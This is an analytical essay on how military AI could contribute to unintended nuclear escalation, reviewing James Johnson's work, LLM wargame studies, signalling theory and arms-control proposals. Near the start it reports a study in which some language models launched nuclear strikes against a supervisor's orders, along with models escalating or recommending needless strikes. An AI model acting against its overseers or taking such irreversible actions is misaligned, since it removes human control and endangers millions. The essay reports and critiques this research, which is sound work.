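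Earlier games had produced similar alarm. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries each over 14 simulated days, with ten runs of each set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one that developers had not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This finding is relevant to Johnson's worry about moves that commanders never intended.

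Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the Rivera experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. In separate tests, asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation, including a warning that adversaries might misinterpret the model's actions, cut the score by only 8%.

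Two studies from August 2026 suggest that machine advice may be too inconsistent to help governments send clear signals. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. When they asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A government that followed such advice might threaten force one day and hold back the next for no reason, and its rival would try to interpret the change.

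Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language can also affect what a model recommends. In a scenario where a nuclear strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Two governments using the same software in different languages could therefore still lack a shared context. But five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language.

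Both studies involved single decisions, with no exchange of signals. None of the games between models tests whether a machine can read a human adversary, or how people react when they can't tell who chose a move.

### People misread signals too

Johnson's claim compares machines with people, and people have a poor record of judging signals. He notes that strategic game theory influenced American bombing plans in Vietnam and that it underestimated uncertainty and human psychology. Washington misjudged how its signals would affect Hanoi, and no AI was involved. To test whether machines are worse, researchers could record players' intentions, give people and models the same ambiguous messages from those players, and count the mistakes each makes.

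States can also make their signals easier to believe by making them costly. Sacks describes two methods, both from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their reputation on a promise, or sink costs by paying up front, for example to station troops abroad. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin, so that a Soviet attack on the city would also be an attack on American soldiers. A brigade of robots would probably have been less convincing, since no one would have died if it were destroyed. RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

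Restraint is harder to prove by spending money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers states that might gain a decisive advantage over their rivals. An aggressive state would spend as much as a peaceful one to look harmless, then attack once it was strong enough. A promise works better if there is a penalty for breaking it, because only a state that breaks its word suffers the penalty. Withdrawing warships costs little and is easy to reverse, so the state in the strait would do well to make a public promise too.

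*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) shows mathematically that a signal can have a low cost if a state commits in advance to a rule linking its resolve to its actions. A costly action, usually read as a sign of resolve, can even indicate a lack of it. When a state is very likely to be resolute, the rule may have it do nothing costly if it is resolute and take a slightly costly action if it isn't. A program that had learned to treat costly actions as signs of resolve would draw the wrong conclusion, as would a general who didn't know the rule.

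Software could help here because a program is a rule set in advance. States won't publish the code that controls their nuclear forces, and a rival couldn't easily check that they were running the published version. They could more easily agree on narrow rules for behaviour that others can observe. If both navies in the strait had announced that their drones would never come within five kilometres of a crewed ship, the admiral would know that the approaching drone was either malfunctioning or under new orders. The admiral wouldn't know which, but would have a specific question to ask the other side before opening fire.

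## How a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it

Two governments could understand each other's signals and still start a nuclear war unintentionally if one attacked something the other's nuclear forces depended on. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen traced this danger to three causes: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. In the 2021 article, Johnson keeps all three and examines what AI adds to each.

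### Posen's three causes

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make others feel less safe, often because they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Johnson adds that governments value nuclear weapons for status as well as protection, so they may see a rival's conventional forces as a threat to those weapons. AI gives them more reason for this fear, because it can help conventional missiles and drones find nuclear targets. If the frightened state then makes threats, its rival may think they are unprovoked. Dependence on digital networks also gives each side a reason to attack the other's networks before it loses its own.

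In the confusion of battle, known as the fog of war, leaders lose track of their own forces and misjudge the enemy's. Johnson thinks today's leaders receive too much information of doubtful origin, and AI lets more people forge it. Overloaded leaders fall back on mental shortcuts. He suggests that in an extreme case, a populist leader might trust social media over the intelligence services.

Offensive doctrine leads armed forces to plan early strikes deep in enemy territory, where nuclear forces may be. Johnson adds that the major powers use some of the same command systems for conventional and nuclear missions, and that several regional powers seem willing to use a nuclear weapon early to avoid a conventional defeat. He also draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a leader who is losing a war may take bigger risks.

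Much of this would be true without machine learning. Posen wrote about conventional attacks on nuclear forces in 1991, and shared command systems are dangerous whether a person or a machine picks the targets. AI's most distinctive contribution is to the search for hidden weapons.

### From a conventional strike to a nuclear decision

Johnson's main example is a war between the United States and China. With some details filled in for illustration, it could go like this:

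1. American software sorts images from satellites and drones, and finds Chinese mobile missile launchers much faster than human analysts could.
2. US forces attack launchers and a command centre to protect their ships from conventional missiles. But China mixes its conventional and nuclear missile forces, and the command centre serves both.
3. Chinese leaders lose contact with some of their nuclear forces. They can't tell whether this was a side effect or the start of a disarming strike, with missile defences ready to stop whatever survives.
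4. They fear that they will lose their nuclear weapons unless they use them soon.

The software in this example works perfectly. It finds real launchers, and American commanders attack them for ordinary military reasons.

An attack meant to disarm China would be very hard to carry out. If a state had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A single flaw in the launchers' camouflage might expose them all and make the odds much better, but the attacker could hardly be sure of that beforehand. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that most leaders wouldn't attempt such a strike without a certainty that AI can't give them.

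Johnson again argues that the adversary's beliefs about a capability matter more than the capability itself. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Zatsepina (2026), using Russia as the main case, adds that nuclear powers' different ideas of deterrence could make misperceptions more likely. If beliefs matter this much, exaggerated accounts of military AI are themselves dangerous. Johnson has also complained about such accounts, which he blames on films such as *The Terminator*.

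But even a badly frightened government needs a reason to think that firing would help. Suppose its leaders rate the harm of being disarmed at 100 and the harm of a nuclear exchange at 80, and that waiting does no harm if the fear is unfounded. If they put the chance that a disarming strike has begun at *b*, the expected harm of waiting is 100*b*, so firing makes sense to them only if *b* is above 80%. If they believed that one nuclear warning shot would end the attack with a total harm of 20, the threshold would fall to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a state's belief that limited nuclear use would work may matter as much as its fear of AI.

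Leaders can also respond without firing, by dispersing their launchers, raising the alert level or giving commanders advance permission to launch. These steps are much more likely than an immediate nuclear strike, but they make an unauthorized launch easier or look like preparations for an attack.

### New rungs on the ladder

Herman Kahn pictured conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from minor manoeuvring before a crisis to "spasm or insensate war". Firebreaks, thresholds that people hesitate to cross, separate some of the rungs, and the most important one divides conventional from nuclear weapons. Johnson argues that AI adds rungs and creates shortcuts between existing ones, so two states can more easily misjudge where they are on the ladder.

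If a cyberattack disables a command network used for both conventional and nuclear forces, the attacker might place it low on the escalation ladder because nobody died, while the victim might place it just below nuclear war. A state can also use such an attack to threaten its rival's nuclear deterrent without first fighting a large conventional war.

This is a useful way to think about disagreements over thresholds, but Johnson doesn't say how many rungs AI adds or where they belong. Kahn's ladder was already flexible, since states could skip rungs or climb back down. To test whether AI makes misjudgements more common, researchers could ask officers from rival countries to rank the same actions, some involving AI and some not, and see whether they disagree more about the AI ones.

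In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson also describes an "AI-security dilemma". According to Arms Control Today, it has three distinctive features:

- Breakthroughs could come so suddenly that states rush to be first.
- Civilian technology, such as communication and navigation satellites, has potential military uses, so a rival may mistake a peaceful project for a threat.
- Private firms and markets drive much of the progress, so states come to fear companies that no government fully controls.

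The review's example of the power of private firms is Elon Musk's decision to change how Starlink, his satellite internet service, operated, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat. But the company seems to have acted out of caution in that case. Together, the three features explain a peacetime arms race better than a sudden decision to use nuclear weapons. In a war, they would mainly affect what leaders believe. Governments can count a rival's missiles but have to guess how good its software is, and a frightened government may overestimate it.

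### When a third party starts the war

Johnson uses a fictional leak about missile launchers to show how catalytic escalation could work. During tension between State A and State B, someone floods social media and open-source mapping sites with false satellite images and other data that seem to show State A moving its mobile nuclear launchers suspiciously. State B can't verify the information, its generals press for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

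In the Modern War Institute essay that presents this case, Johnson admits that the crisis could end safely. Fake-detection software might expose the images or their source in time, or State A might reassure State B through diplomats or a private channel. He worries that once a forgery has spread widely, neither people nor machines can easily stop it. That is true of public opinion, but State B's leaders would also have their own satellites and spies. The forgery is most dangerous if State B has poor intelligence or its leaders already expect an attack.

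The essay also describes an attack on both states at once, with each blaming the other. This would be harder to sort out, because each government would have real damage to investigate and might dismiss the other's denials.

Johnson's main real-world example is the crisis of February 2019, when a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir brought India and Pakistan close to war. False and doctored images spread on social media during a heated Indian election campaign. In the 2021 article, he says these images inflamed emotions and encouraged calls for retaliation. His summary of that article for the Modern War Institute, *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age*, goes further and attributes the near-conflict to "disinformation, deception, and misperception".

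The more cautious version is better supported. The case shows that falsehoods spread widely in a nuclear crisis, but not that they can start a war. The bombing gave India a motive to retaliate even without the false images. To show that disinformation caused the retaliation, we would need evidence that Indian leaders acted because of it, or because of public anger it created. Johnson also doesn't show that AI produced the images. The crisis ended quickly, after Pakistan shot down an Indian jet, captured its pilot and sent him home.

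### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may encourage small wars that could grow into larger ones. In the 1960s the strategist Glenn Snyder argued that when two states can destroy each other, the fear of all-out war makes both feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. This is known as the stability–instability paradox. The University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article* gives the example of the 1999 Kargil War. Pakistan sent troops and militants into Indian territory, assuming that India's fear of nuclear escalation would limit its response. India retook the territory, and the war stayed local.

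The stability–instability paradox has two interpretations. On the "red-line" model, nuclear deterrence keeps small wars small, so they carry little nuclear risk. On the "brinkmanship" model, states gain an advantage by raising the risk that events will get out of control, so any small war might turn nuclear. In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) favours the brinkmanship model. The Kargil war is consistent with both models, because either good judgement or good luck may explain why the fighting stayed local.

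Johnson also uses the paradox to question the benefits of AI in warning and command systems. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that better brakes wouldn't make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. Johnson likewise expects leaders with better systems to take bigger risks. He is probably partly right, but if the added risk always cancelled out the improvement, no safety measure would help, including the ones he recommends.

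### What the flash war leaves out

The flash war that opens *AI and the Bomb* is set in June 2025 and lasts less than two hours. Johnson gave a timetable in his 2022 essay:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel and sinks it |
| 07:20 | After cyberattacks and suspicious movements of Chinese nuclear launchers, an American decision-support system recommends a show of force |
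| 07:25 | The White House authorizes an autonomous bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:40 | A Chinese system raises its estimate of the threat of an American strike |
| 07:45–07:50 | The system recommends a conventional attack on American forces in the Pacific, and Chinese leaders approve it |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike |

The story then skips to the aftermath, with millions dead. Johnson says political leaders authorized the nuclear exchange, but he doesn't show the president hearing the recommendation, asking about alternatives or deciding to accept it, even though this is the step that most needs explaining.

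Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, argues that most nuclear scenarios have this weakness. Since 1945 nuclear states have fought many wars, lost some of them and never used a nuclear weapon, yet scenarios usually take the decision for granted. Michaels proposes that a plausible scenario should:

- show why leaders would prefer nuclear weapons to other ways of achieving their aims
- describe circumstances extreme enough to overturn the long practice of not using them
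- identify who decides, and when
- show that those leaders understand how much the decision would change world politics

The flash war scenario does poorly on all four. The United States wants to make China call off a conventional attack, but nothing in the story shows why a conventional response wouldn't be enough. Other political details are careless too, such as Taiwan's president winning a third term, which the constitution forbids. And no one in the story acts as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer received a warning of five American missiles. According to Chatham House, he judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would be unlikely to consist of only five.

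Michaels also cites wargames that the economist Thomas Schelling ran on the 1961 Berlin crisis. Schelling found it extraordinarily difficult to keep the crisis going, because the players' actions tended to "damp down". Kahn had a good reply to this kind of argument, which was that he once had colleagues write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and it seemed too implausible even though the war had happened.

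The historical record is only slightly reassuring. If the chance of nuclear use were 1% a year, the world would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without it. Few past crises involved AI advice, so they provide little evidence about its effects.

In *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), Johnson gives a reasonable defence of fiction, arguing that imagined futures can make policymakers less confident that they control events. He concedes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) that his arguments are "mostly deductive" because evidence on nuclear escalation is so limited. In the 2024 article, he acknowledges that fictional accounts of war rest on unfalsifiable hypotheses.

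Yet the same article says that its scenarios support the brinkmanship model and "expand the existing evidentiary base". They can't do either, because Johnson chose what happens in them. A scenario can show that a path to war is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Johnson has also changed the scenarios freely. The 2024 article moves the flash war to 2030 but keeps the clock times. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), the war takes 48 hours, and the opposing AI systems belong to China and Taiwan.

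The other scenario in the 2024 article, "Operation Island Freedom", is more convincing. China invades Taiwan, and Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon sends a bomber to attack a naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China believes its nuclear deterrent is under attack. It strikes American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and explodes a nuclear device high above the ocean off Hawaii as a warning.

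This war has a clear political cause, and China has a recognizable reason for using a nuclear weapon. A 2022 wargame at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, lends the scenario some support. Johnson reports that both sides crossed red lines they didn't know about, and that the game suggested China might carry out a limited nuclear demonstration. But AI matters much less here than in the flash war, because the attack on Hainan would have been just as dangerous if a human crew had crippled the carrier.

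P. W. Singer, who with August Cole coined the term "fictional intelligence" for the kind of storytelling Johnson uses, is also sceptical of the conclusions such stories reach. He argues in AI Frontiers that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions.

### The record of cyber operations and recent wars

The strongest empirical objection is Erica and Shawn Lonergan's finding, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), that cyber operations have rarely led to escalation. If they are right, it is hard to see why a cyberattack would be such a likely route from a crisis to nuclear war.

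The record of past cyber operations doesn't settle whether Johnson is right, because they have seldom affected nuclear forces in wartime. The United States has allegedly used them to undermine Iranian and North Korean confidence in their missile and nuclear programmes, but not during a major war. A government that tolerates espionage in peacetime might react differently if its warning network failed during a bombing campaign. Johnson describes the use of new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis as "empirically untested".

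Michaels notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear policy listed a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as a possible reason for nuclear use. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones, smuggled into Russia by truck, destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia responded only with conventional attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that any physical strike on nuclear forces will set off a nuclear response. However, Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it wasn't close to being disarmed. A state with a few dozen warheads might have feared that a similar attack would disarm it.

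In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Again, neither used nuclear weapons. The 2026 war against Iran, in which American commanders relied heavily on AI, can't show how a state acts when it fears losing its nuclear arsenal, because Iran didn't have one.

### Johnson's remedies

In the 2021 article, Johnson proposes banning attacks on NC3, limiting or banning autonomous nuclear-armed missiles and the use of AI in nuclear command systems and launch decisions, and holding wider talks between nuclear powers. He would also let agreements set different limits for each side, since rivals rarely have matching forces.

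A ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would address the American strike on the Chinese command centre most directly. But states would have to reveal which systems it covered, and a government could protect its conventional headquarters by putting nuclear communications in the same building. Johnson concedes that a ban on cyberattacks against these systems would do little to stop terrorists or hackers working secretly for a state.

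Johnson's proposal to separate nuclear from conventional systems would avoid the problem of shared headquarters, but it would be expensive. Limits on AI in launch systems would be easier to accept but would reduce this risk much less, because this kind of escalation starts with conventional weapons.

Johnson also suggests using AI to verify arms control agreements. Software could search satellite images of missile factories and test ranges for signs of cheating, which would reduce the need for inspectors at sensitive sites. But software that can count a rival's mobile launchers can also help target them. States would need to agree on what the software may look for and how often. They might have it check a sample of declared sites instead of tracking every launcher.

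Johnson recognizes that technical fixes can create new weaknesses and that no combination of safeguards can eliminate the risk. A treaty that bans future breakthroughs is especially difficult to verify because there is nothing yet to inspect. He therefore thinks any solution must be as much political as technological. Rivals competing for an advantage in AI would have to accept some vulnerability now to make an unintended war less likely later.
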